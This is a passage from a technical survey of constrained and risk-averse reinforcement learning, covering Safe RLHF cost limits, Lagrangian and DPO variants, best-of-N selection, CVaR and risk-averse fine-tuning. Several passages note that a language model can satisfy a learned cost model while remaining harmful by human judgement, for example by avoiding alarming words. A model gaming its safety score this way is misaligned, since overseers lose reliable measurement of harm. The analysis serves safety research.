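A Safety Gym robot can incur cost at any of 1,000 steps, whereas Safe RLHF gives the whole response a single cost score, just as it does for reward. The constrained problem keeps the same mathematical form, but the model has no running total of harm to manage and no chance to recover from an early mistake. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation.

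A constrained problem over text can have more steps. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) defines a cost for each action and limits the total. Its test is a small proof of concept in a text-based navigation game with moving danger zones, which is closer to Safety Gym than to a chat assistant.

The cost also comes from a different source. A simulator records exactly when a robot touches a danger zone, whereas the cost model predicts a crowdworker's judgement. In the first round, it put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero. In the second and third rounds, which included attack prompts, the figure was about 85%. Training favours helpful answers that are harmful but that the cost model scores as harmless, so a language model can meet the limit by the learned score while breaking it by human judgement.

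The labels also treat all 14 categories alike, regardless of severity, so a vulgar joke and instructions for a terrorist attack both count as unsafe. The harmlessness rankings can push the worse answer's cost higher, but that cost is in log odds, like InstructGPT's reward, and measures damage just as poorly.

### How safe answers pay for harmful ones

When a cost limit applies to the average over prompts, good behaviour on one prompt can make up for bad behaviour on another. For example, if the limit is −3 and the ten prompts are nine ordinary requests and one request for instructions to poison somebody, a model could give the instructions and still meet the limit, provided its costs on the other nine were low enough.

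| Model's behaviour | Cost of each ordinary answer | Cost of the poison answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the poison request | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Explains how to poison somebody | −4 | +6 | −3 |
| Explains in more damaging detail, with extra-safe ordinary answers | −6 | +24 | −3 |

All three models satisfy the limit. Costs of this size occurred in later experiments with one of the Beaver cost models, where some answers had costs above 20 and others near −20.

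Safe episodes can also offset unsafe ones in robotics, but to a lesser extent. A Safety Gym episode can't cost less than 0, so with a limit of 25, a clean episode can offset at most 25 units of excess cost in other episodes. The language model's cost can fall below zero, so making an already safe answer safer can offset more cost in other answers.

That credit is out of proportion to the harm prevented. Lowering an answer's cost from −4 to −8 reduces its probability of being unsafe from 1.8% to 0.03%, while lowering another's from +2 to −2 reduces it from 88% to 12%. Both changes reduce the total cost by 4, so they count equally towards the limit.

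The multiplier carries this problem into the model's training. In the table, the poison answer costs 10 more than a refusal, so its penalised reward is higher whenever the reward model rates it more than 10λ above the refusal. The same λ applies to every prompt, and it falls while the average cost is below the limit. Many harmless prompts can therefore reduce the penalty for harm on the few dangerous ones. With 999 ordinary answers at −4 and a limit of −3, a single dangerous answer could cost up to 996, so the limit would not restrict it.

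Few of the Beaver models' final answers were harmful, so offsetting evidently didn't make the models unsafe. However, their first-round prompts came mainly from safety datasets, and the team adjusted the mix before each round. A commercial assistant gets mostly ordinary requests, so if its developers trained it on a representative sample with the same kind of limit, dangerous prompts would count for very little in the average cost.

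The direct remedy is to return to a limit on each response. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a prompt and its response as safe only if the cost of that pair is zero or less. Averaging only the positive part of each cost has a similar effect. In the second row of the table, the nine ordinary answers would then count as 0 and the poison answer as 6, for an average of 0.6. A limit of zero on that average would rule out the poison answer however safe the others were.

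### Finding the price without the swings

The multiplier method also takes a lot of compute and is unstable. It needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the chat model, and the multiplier keeps changing while the chat model learns. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, University of Pennsylvania, 2024) computes the multiplier before training starts, so it stays fixed.

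The KL penalty makes this possible. For any fixed λ, the best policy over all possible distributions has a known formula:

π_λ(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( (R(y,x) − λ C(y,x)) / β )

The best policy raises the reference model's probability for responses with high reward and lowers it for responses with high cost. In the warehouse example, this removes the tie between the two routes. If the reference robot takes each route half the time and β is 1, the best policy changes smoothly with λ and takes the fast route a quarter of the time at λ ≈ 1.77.

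With the formula, the upper bound on the return is a smooth convex function of λ that depends only on samples from the reference model. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with 128 responses from the reproduced Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts. They score the samples once, find the λ that minimizes the bound, and then train the chat model once with λ fixed at that value. They also define the cost limit as a required improvement over the reference model, which cancels any constant that the cost model adds to its scores for all answers to a given prompt.

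The formula describes an ideal policy that can give any response any probability, and a real network only approximates it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, tested how this approximation affects the safety limit by setting targets of 3 to 9 points of improvement in average safety score over Alpaca-7B. The one-shot method tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones.

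Their own method starts from the one-shot price and corrects it against the model's actual behaviour.

1. Train the chat model for one pass over the data at the current price.
2. Sample 64 answers to each of 600 prompts and measure the improvement in safety.
3. Raise the price if the improvement is below the target, lower it if it is above, and repeat.

With the same total number of passes, this method came closer to all the targets and was more helpful at the same level of safety. As in Paternain and colleagues' result for robots, the guarantee depends on how closely the network can imitate any policy. Here, though, the bound on the error in meeting the limit grows with the square root of the mismatch between the network and the policy.

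Zhang and colleagues also trained LLaMA2-7B under two limits at once, one on harmlessness and one on humour. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when they required a gain of 0.2 in each, but fell slightly below its starting point when they required a gain of 1.0 in each. In the safety experiments, the main scores came from the same reward and cost models that guided training, so they show that the method hits a numerical target but are weaker evidence of how harmful people would judge the outputs to be.

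Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also saves memory, because it trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. It relies on the formula above, which implies that the reward can be recovered from a trained model's probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO is hard to apply to constrained training because labellers rank answers by helpfulness and by harm, but not by the combination R − λC.

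Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid this problem in two stages. They first train a model on the helpfulness rankings alone and use its probabilities in place of the reward. They then rearrange the formula to express the cost in terms of that model and a second one, which they train on the harm rankings while adjusting λ. This requires two trained models instead of three. They also prove bounds on the loss of reward and on the violation of the limit.

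Du and colleagues compare their method with related ones. One trains a single model, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair whenever the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. Du and colleagues report significantly better results than this method on their own tests. Another method needs the right multiplier in advance, although the multiplier is supposed to follow from the limit. They also acknowledge that these methods, including their own, replace a limit on each response with a limit on the average over responses, because the original problem is hard to solve with neural networks.

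### Confidence, and a penalty that switches off

Even a limit on average cost may not hold in practice, because developers estimate the average from a finite sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on Safe RLHF, points out that the original method does not bound the probability that the finished model exceeds the limit.

Suppose 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −3 and a standard deviation of 10. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true average is then about −2.5. A developer who wants that much confidence can certify the model for a limit of −2.4 but not −3, and so has to train the model to an average cost somewhat below the limit. Being confident that the average is under the limit doesn't reduce the harm that an average can hide.

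Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, most of them at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

maximise E[R] − λ · max(0, E[c] − d)

In the warehouse example, an ordinary penalty of 2 per unit of cost makes the robot always take the slow route. If the penalty applies only above the limit, the robot can take the fast route up to a quarter of the time without penalty. Beyond that, each unit of cost adds 1.5 in reward but 2 in penalty, so the best choice is to take the fast route exactly a quarter of the time. The same holds for any penalty above 1.5, so the designer only needs to set the penalty high enough.

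Pandit and colleagues' theorem bounds the violation by ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. The argument is that a policy's penalties won't exceed its gain in reward. But if rewards can be as low as −R_max, that gain can be as large as 2R_max, and the argument seems to need a λ twice as large. In any case, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed λ and don't measure R_max, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they trained.

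They also replaced the cost model, after finding that the original reacted to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, one safe reply was that the character should call a locksmith or wait. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Safe RLHF cost model scored this reply as unsafe, at 0.80, and theirs scored it 0.05. Sensitivity to alarming words is a serious problem for a cost limit, because a language model can lower its score by avoiding certain words.

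They also argue, less convincingly, that rankings outweigh the safe and unsafe labels because five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels. But in the loss function that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so there are twenty label terms and ten ranking terms. With those weights, ranking a safe answer as the worst of five safe ones isn't enough to push its score above zero.

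The new cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels, and its scores lie between 0 and 1. Because no answer can score below 0, safe answers can offset harmful ones only to a limited extent. With a limit of 0.05 on the average score, a model could still give five fully harmful answers in 100 if the rest scored 0. Pandit and colleagues say that they enforce safety on average, and argue that a limit on each response would make training brittle.

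Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, on both ordinary prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The team assembled the evaluation prompts themselves. They also labelled any content that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, so some of the safety gain may come from a stricter definition of safety.

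### Applying the limit while generating text

A cost limit can also be applied after training, when the model generates responses. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), mainly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, leave the language model unchanged. They sample several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest R − λC, a procedure called best-of-N. They find λ beforehand on a small set of prompts, using the same kind of one-variable curve as the one-shot method.

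On Llama-3.2-3B, the search set λ, the weight on cost, to 0.6. Lower values broke the limit on average cost, and higher values met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Qwen-2.5-3B showed the same pattern, as did a check on an 8B Llama model. Changing the limit requires only a new search for λ. However, the limit applies to the average over prompts, and the method can only choose among the responses it has sampled for each prompt, so it returns a harmful response if all of them are harmful.

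The team also tried applying the cost penalty to each token during generation. This is harder because the reward and cost models were trained on complete answers, and a half-finished sentence often doesn't show whether the answer will be harmful. Methods that scored unfinished text with a model meant for complete answers did poorly on helpfulness. The best token-level method trained a separate network to predict the final score from the text so far. A running cost budget like the one in *Saute RL* would have the same problem, since it requires a cost for the text before the text is complete.

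Chittepu and colleagues also independently tested Safe RLHF as one of the baselines on their 3B Llama model. It had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods, according to both the Beaver reward and cost models and GPT-4o-mini. Best-of-N came close to a preference-based training method, but not to Safe RLHF.

The Beaver models rated best-of-N answers as much less harmful when λ was raised, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the Beaver models, and the team concludes that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into a general impression. That is plausible, and it would also weaken the original comparison with fixed weights, which used GPT-4 as the judge. But the Beaver cost model comes from the same line of work as the training signal, so best-of-N may be finding answers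 that score well on it without being much safer.

### The size of the experiments

The models in this line of work are small, and most of the researchers are at universities.

| Work | Institutions | Models | Main prompts for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Peking University | Alpaca-7B | The team's own set |
| Huang and colleagues | University of Pennsylvania | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF |
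| Zhang and colleagues | University of Pennsylvania, University of Tennessee, Amazon | Alpaca-7B, LLaMA2-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF |
| Pandit and colleagues | New Jersey Institute of Technology, Heritage Institute of Technology | 7B cost model | The team's own set |
| Chittepu and colleagues | University of Massachusetts Amherst | Llama and Qwen at 3B, one check at 8B | BeaverTails |

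Du and colleagues ran their tests on PKU-SafeRLHF and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from models. By 2022, OpenAI had already applied RLHF to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as Alpaca-7B. Zhang and colleagues list large models and complex constraints as remaining challenges for their method.

Several of the experiments also use the same Alpaca model, prompts from the same family of datasets, and Beaver cost models as the training signal, the judge or both, so their results are not independent. If those cost models respond to wording more than meaning, the same error affects much of the evidence.

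## Training on the worst outcomes: conditional value-at-risk

Most cost limits, for robots and language models, apply to an average over all episodes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst ones. A learner can maximise the CVaR of its return directly or keep the CVaR of its cost under a limit.

### Exponential utility

Caution entered the mathematics of sequential decisions long before CVaR did. According to *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Howard and Matheson made the first study of risk-sensitive decision processes, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They maximised the certain equivalent of the return, which is the fixed payment that a cautious person would accept in place of an uncertain one. With an exponential utility function it is

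CE(R) = −(1/γ) log E[ e^(−γR) ]

where R is the return and a larger γ means more caution. For small γ this is roughly the average return minus γ/2 times its variance. For larger γ the worst returns dominate, because the exponential grows so fast.

Of the two policies introduced at the beginning, A always costs 1 and B costs 100 in 1% of episodes. B is as bad as a certain cost of 1.7 at γ = 0.01 and 54 at γ = 0.1, while A is equivalent to a cost of 1 at both values.

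The exponential also turns a sum of rewards into a product, so a planner can still work backwards from the last step to the first. This is dynamic programming, the basis of most planning methods, and Howard and Matheson adapted its two standard algorithms. But γ is hard to choose. A tenfold change in γ moves B from slightly worse than A to 54 times worse, and an engineer who wants the worst 1% of runs to be tolerable has no direct way to work out which value of γ to use.

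### Value-at-risk and coherence

Banks used a measure that was easier to interpret, value-at-risk (VaR), which is the threshold that marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes, commonly 10%, 5% or 1%. But *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a sensible measure should have, and VaR lacks the last of them. A position that never does worse than another should not count as riskier. Doubling a position should double its risk. Adding a sure sum of money should lower the risk by that sum. The risk of two positions together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

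VaR lacks the last property. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of an accident that costs 100. At α = 5%, each robot's VaR is 0, because 96% of its outcomes cost nothing. The chance of at least one accident is 7.84%, so the VaR of their combined cost is 100. VaR also doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond the threshold are. Policy B has a VaR of 0 at α = 5%, and it would still be 0 if the accident cost 10,000.

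CVaR averages all the outcomes in the worst fraction, so it fixes both faults. The robots have a CVaR of 80 each, and the pair has a CVaR of about 103, well below their sum of 160.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR seems to require finding the threshold first and then averaging beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to do both at once. For returns, where low is bad, their formula becomes

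CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w − (1/α) · E[ max(0, w − R) ] }

Here w is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below w, with episodes above w counting as zero. Raising w slightly increases the first term by the same amount, but it also increases the shortfall of every episode already below w. The net effect raises the value of the expression as long as fewer than a fraction α of episodes lie below w, so the best w is the VaR, and the value of the expression at that w is the CVaR.

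Suppose ten delivery runs return 12, 9, 11, −20, 10, 8, 13, 2, 14 and 11, and α is 0.2. The worst 20% are the two runs that returned −20 and 2, which average −9. The formula gives −10 at w = 0, −9 at w = 2 and −10.5 at w = 10. Its maximum is −9, which it reaches at every w from 2 to 8, and the lower end of that range, 2, is the VaR.

Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted to choose investment portfolios, and the formula let them search for the portfolio and the threshold together. When the loss is a convex function of the portfolio, so is the joint problem, and with sampled data it often reduces to linear programming. Minimizing VaR, by contrast, can involve many local optima. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extended the method to distributions with jumps. Policy B needs this extension because its threshold cost is 0, so averaging every episode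 at or above the threshold would include all of them and give 1. The general definition counts only enough zero-cost episodes to fill the worst 5%, and gives 20.

### The gradient on ten episodes

An investor's portfolio barely affects market prices, but a robot's policy changes the probabilities of its outcomes. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) showed how to improve CVaR when the policy has this effect. It extended the policy gradient, the standard method that runs a batch of episodes and makes the actions in better episodes more likely. Let p(r) be the probability density of return r under a policy with parameters θ, and let ν be the VaR.

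1. CVaR is (1/α) ∫ r p(r) dr, taken over returns up to ν.
2. A change in θ alters both p and ν. The derivative is therefore (1/α) [ ∫ r ∇p dr + ν p(ν) ∇ν ].
3. The tail always holds probability α, so ∫ p dr = α whatever θ is. Differentiating this gives p(ν) ∇ν = −∫ ∇p dr.
4. Substituting step 3 into step 2 leaves (1/α) ∫ (r − ν) ∇p dr.
5. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, this is an average over the worst episodes:

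∇CVaR = E[ (R − ν) · ∇log p | R ≤ ν ]

For a whole episode, ∇log p is the sum of ∇log π(action | state) over its steps. The environment's probabilities drop out because θ doesn't affect them, so the learner doesn't need a model of the environment.

The learner runs N episodes, sorts the returns from lowest to highest and uses the one at position αN to estimate ν. For the ten delivery runs with α = 0.2, the estimate is 2. The table compares each episode's weight in the update with its weight in an ordinary policy gradient, which subtracts the average return of 7 and divides by 10.

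| Return | Ordinary weight | CVaR weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.7 | −11 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 to 14 (eight episodes) | +0.1 to +0.7 | 0 |

Eight of the ten episodes lie outside the tail and contribute nothing. The episode that returned 2 is in the tail, but it sets the threshold, so its weight is also zero. The whole update therefore comes from the episode that returned −20, which gets about four times its ordinary weight.

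Subtracting ν is necessary here, although in an ordinary policy gradient the learner can subtract any constant without changing the result on average. Leaving ν out would give weights of −10 and +1, so the learner would try to repeat its second-worst run. If every return were 100 points higher, the weights would be +40 and +51, and it would try to repeat its two worst runs. Tamar and colleagues show that without ν the estimate does not converge to the correct gradient, and that its error can be arbitrarily large.

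Even the correct estimator is biased, because the sampled threshold differs from the true one, but the bias shrinks as 1/√N. Their proof that training reaches a local optimum requires batches that keep growing, though slowly. With a step size of 1/i at update i, a batch of (log i)⁴ episodes is enough, or about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth update.

### Tetris

Tamar and colleagues tried the method on Tetris, with the usual 10 by 20 board and seven shapes. A player earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points for clearing one, two, three or four lines at once, which rewards waiting to clear several lines together, and each game stopped at 1,000 steps. They started from a policy that had some ordinary training and continued with either the ordinary gradient or the CVaR gradient. They set α to 0.05 and used 1,000 games per update, so at most 50 games were in the tail for each update.

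The CVaR policy had a lower average score but a higher average over its worst 5% of games. The biggest difference was that the CVaR policy more strongly avoided wells, which are deep empty columns between filled ones. A well can bring in a large score once the right piece arrives, but the stack rises while the player waits.

At α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, only two games fall in the tail, and one of them sets the threshold. Importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast here. It draws bad games more often than they naturally occur and reduces their weights to compensate.

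The experiment shows that the gradient works on a problem too large for exact planning and that the resulting caution is sensible. It is weaker evidence about disasters, because the worst outcome in Tetris is a low score and the team altered the scoring to sharpen the contrast.

### A limit on the worst cases

A designer may prefer to keep the average return as the goal and put the limit on the tail of the cost. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) and Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms for problems of this kind. Chow and colleagues minimise an expected cost under one of two limits, either on the CVaR of the total cost or on the probability that the total exceeds a given level. With a separate reward, as in a CMDP, the Lagrangian for a CVaR limit is

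L = J(π) − λ ( w + (1/α) E[ max(0, C − w) ] − d )

C is the total cost of an episode, and J, λ and d are the return, multiplier and limit as before. The expression in brackets is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for costs, minus the limit. The learner now adjusts the policy, the multiplier and the threshold w, adjusting w to minimize the expression in brackets.

This limit cuts the warehouse robot's use of the fast route from 25% of trips to 1.25%. But conditional value-at-risk is harder to estimate than an average, because the worst 5% of a 30-episode Safety Gym batch is only one and a half episodes.

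### When the best plan changes midway

CVaR causes a problem for planning that an average does not. Suppose a delivery robot gets a return of 10 on 95% of days. On the other 5%, the road is blocked, and the robot can either wait, for a return of 2, or take a detour, which has a 90% chance of a return of 8 and a 10% chance of −20.

In the morning, before anyone knows whether the road is blocked, the worst 5% of days are exactly the blocked ones. They average 5.2 with the detour and 2 with waiting, so the best plan is to take the detour. At the roadblock, the worst 5% of the remaining outcomes average −20 with the detour and 2 with waiting, so waiting is now better by the same criterion.

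Researchers call this time inconsistency. Dynamic programming assumes that the rest of a good plan is still good when judged from partway through, and CVaR breaks that assumption. The best policy can also depend on the whole history of the episode, whereas the current state is enough when optimizing an average.

Conditional value-at-risk also doesn't penalize a plan for being wasteful in its lucky cases. If the delivery robot needlessly lost 2 points on every clear day, its worst 5% of days would still average 5.2. Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) gives a three-state example in which two plans tie when judged from the start, although one of them incurs an unnecessary cost in a branch that turned out well.

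### A running threshold in the state

Bäuerle and Ott's remedy starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed threshold w, the task is to minimise the expected shortfall below w, which is an ordinary average except that the shortfall depends on the total return. So they add to the state the amount the agent still has to earn to reach w. Each reward reduces this amount, much as each cost reduces the remaining budget in *Saute RL*. A planner then solves the enlarged problem by ordinary dynamic programming for every w and keeps the best w.

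For the delivery robot, the best threshold is 10. On a blocked day the expected shortfall is 4.8 with the detour and 8 with waiting, so the detour is better whether the robot decides in the morning or at the roadblock. Bäuerle and Ott point out that a decision-maker who fixes the threshold instead of the fraction α stays consistent over time.

They illustrate the method with a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the stake. A gambler who cares only about the average should bet everything each time, and ends with 160 units about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The table shows the average final capital in the worst cases, from 100,000 simulated runs of each policy. Each row is a policy that maximises CVaR at a different value of α.

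| Policy for the worst | Worst 88% | Worst 51% | Worst 25% | Worst 8% | Worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 51% | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 9.23 | 8.68 | 7.36 | 2.61 | 0.00 |
| 8% | 5.94 | 5.90 | 5.80 | 5.36 | 3.96 |
| 2.5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Each policy is the best one in its own column. The policy optimized for the worst 25% of outcomes still loses everything in at least 2.5% of games, because averaging over a quarter of outcomes lets ordinary results offset a few ruinous ones. At α = 2.5%, the gambler never bets. α therefore determines which disasters the policy leaves possible, and a designer worried about a one-in-a-thousand event gets little protection from α = 5% unless the event is severe enough to move the average of the whole tail.

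Finding these policies takes a lot of computation. In the casino, w can lie anywhere in a range of 400 units, each value requires solving a complete planning problem, and the curve to search may not be convex. Tamar and colleagues had to restrict their Tetris policy to the current board, even though the best policy might also depend on the score so far, but it still played sensibly.

### The risk level as a state

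Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a scheme that needs less computation. It treats CVaR as the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes, when it can make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise policy B's accident rate from 1% to 20%, which raises the expected cost to 20, B's CVaR.

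The adversary's distortions multiply over an episode, and their product must stay within 1/α, so the adversary can't make the worst thing happen at every step. Chow and colleagues therefore concluded that a policy that does well on CVaR also does well when the designer's model of the environment is wrong within the same limit.

The same picture suggests adding the current risk level to the state. On the delivery robot's blocked day, the adversary has used its full factor of 20, so the robot should judge the rest of the day by its plain average, which is a risk level of 100%. The risk level starts at α, and each step multiplies it by the factor the adversary used. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can put a grid on it and interpolate. Chow and colleagues did this on a path-planning problem with thousands of states, and they believed theirs was the first algorithm to find globally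 optimal policies for nontrivial CVaR problems.

### A counterexample

The optimality proof was wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. A fair coin puts the agent in state 1 or state 2. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or gamble, with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of winning 100. The risk level α is 50%.

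If the agent gambles, the worst half of all outcomes is the 20% that lose 50 plus another 30% that gain 10, for an average of −14. If it takes the certain 0, the worst half averages 0, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

Chow and colleagues' scheme lets the adversary choose how to split the worst half of outcomes between the two states, then picks the better action in state 1 for that split.

| Share of the worst half in state 1 | Certain 0 | Gamble | Better of the two |
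|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The lowest value in each of the first two value columns is that action's true CVaR, which is 0 for the certain payoff and −14 for the gamble. The scheme instead reports the lowest value in the last column, 4, which no policy achieves. Achieving it would require choosing an action after learning the adversary's split, but a real policy must choose first. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. The two actions also tie at the 60% split, so the scheme could just as well return the gamble.

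Hau and colleagues name six papers with claims or conjectures of optimality that their result refutes. They say the result also affects work on motion planning for automated vehicles. They thank Yinlam Chow, the lead researcher on the 2015 paper, for comments that inspired the work.

The risk-level method still computes the CVaR of a fixed policy correctly, because a fixed policy doesn't react to the split. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long. A similar decomposition also works for choosing a policy by VaR, because the split is then a maximisation, and the order of two maximisations can be swapped. Bäuerle and Ott's running-threshold method remains correct for the same reason, since its formula maximises over both the threshold and the policy. It therefore looks like the safer method for exact planning, despite its larger state.

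Another response is to change the objective. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) applies a risk measure at every step to the value of what follows, which makes the resulting plans consistent over time but more cautious. On the delivery robot's problem, a nested 5% measure takes the worst 5% of mornings and then the worst 5% of what follows a roadblock, so the robot waits and averages 2 on blocked days instead of 5.2. Chow and colleagues call this kind of measure very conservative because it allows the worst to happen at every step.

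### Sample waste and blindness to success

Policy-gradient methods avoid the planning problem by searching directly for good parameters, but in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) identified two difficulties with learning from the tail.

The ten-run example shows sample waste, where the learner learns from only a fraction α of the episodes it runs. To get 50 tail episodes per update, it must run 1,000 episodes at α = 5% and 50,000 at α = 0.1%.

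Blindness to success means that a CVaR learner discards its successful episodes. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and two runs in ten succeed. An ordinary policy gradient gives the two successes positive weight, so the robot starts to repeat what worked. With CVaR at α = 0.2, only the two worst runs count. Both returned 0, and the threshold is also 0, so every weight is zero and the robot learns nothing. This continues until fewer than 20% of runs fail. At α = 0.05, the robot would have to succeed in more than 95% of runs before it could learn anything. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook this vanishing gradient because they assume continuous rewards. Blindness can also occur when the gradient isn't zero, because a run that discovers a better strategy usually has too high a return to fall in the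 tail, and the learner discards it.

Greenberg and colleagues address both faults with an algorithm called CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk). The soft-risk part starts training at risk level 1, which is the plain average, and gradually lowers it to the target α. The learner therefore trains on its successes early and becomes cautious after it has learned from them. Greenberg and colleagues report that this simple schedule was enough to overcome the blindness to success in their experiments.

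The cross-entropy part is adaptive importance sampling. The learner draws the conditions of each run, such as the weather in a driving simulator, from a distribution that it keeps shifting towards the conditions with the worst returns. It then reweights the runs so that the estimate still refers to normal conditions. Sampling more of the bad conditions also keeps the learner somewhat cautious early in training, when the risk level is still high.

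The drawback, as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* points out, is that someone must control the randomness that causes the bad outcomes. This is usually possible in a simulator but not on a real street. The same paper describes a 2024 alternative that forms the cautious policy by mixing an ordinary policy with an adjustable one. It works mainly when the cautious and ordinary actions are the same in most states. Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models also faces the problem of finding enough bad cases.

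### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning instead trains a critic to predict the full probability distribution of an action's future returns, not just their average. Every episode helps fit that distribution, so good runs are not wasted, and the learner can compute the CVaR of any action from it.

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) applied this to exploration in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*. A cautious learner tends to avoid actions it hasn't tried, so it may never discover that some of them are safe. Their method shifts some of the predicted probability from the lower tail to the upper one, which makes uncertain actions look better so that the learner tries them. On a real street, rather than in a simulator, this optimism would steer the learner toward actions whose risks nobody has measured yet.

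Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step also brings back the inconsistency. A delivery robot that used the 5% CVaR this way would wait at the roadblock, even though the detour is the better plan when judged from the morning. Keramati and colleagues prove that their predictions converge and stay optimistic, but only for a fixed policy and a problem small enough to store in a table.

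## Training language models on their worst outputs

Safe RLHF limits average cost, so very safe answers can make up for harmful ones. Training on the conditional value-at-risk of the answers would prevent this. For a language model, the simplest version is to generate a batch of answers, score them, and train on the lowest-scoring part. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, Texas A&M University, 2025) takes this approach, partly to keep safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. Its method, risk-averse RLHF, also needs no cost model, only a reward model.

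### From the whole batch to its worst part

The method starts with all the data and gradually narrows it to the worst outputs, so that training does not overlook successful ones, a problem called "blindness to success". Greenberg and colleagues used the same approach for simulated control tasks.

1. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tune the model on text of the desired kind, such as positive film reviews, so that it already succeeds some of the time.
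2. In each update, draw 128 prompts, generate one continuation for each, and score the results with an existing classifier.
3. For the first 30 updates, train on all 128.
4. After that, drop the highest-scoring continuations at a constant rate, until 95% of the way through training only the worst fraction α is left.
5. Train on that fraction for the remaining updates.

The training was only mildly risk-averse. In the film review task, α was 40% and training lasted 194 updates. The number of continuations selected for training fell by about one every two updates and reached its final value of 52 at update 185, so the model trained at α = 40% for only the last ten updates. Over the whole run, it trained on about 73% of the continuations. In a second task, α was 20%, and the model trained at that level for the last 15 of 288 updates.

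The update also differs from the CVaR gradient of Tamar and colleagues, which never gives a tail episode a positive weight. Risk-averse RLHF in effect runs ordinary RLHF on a harder selection of examples. It passes the selected continuations to PPO, which compares them with a critic's predictions and rescales the differences to average zero. A continuation among the worst 52 can therefore get a positive weight if it turned out better than the critic predicted.

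### Gains on the hardest prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to continue a film review positively, or continue a Wikipedia discussion comment or a passage of web text without toxic language. The table gives average raw classifier scores on the worst prompts in each test set, and higher is better. Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour, tested here with a larger GPT-2.

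| Model | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on good examples | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse RLHF did best on all three tasks. On the two toxicity tasks, its lead over ordinary RLHF was several times the standard deviation across three training runs. On film reviews, the lead was 0.72 and the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51, so that result is much less certain.

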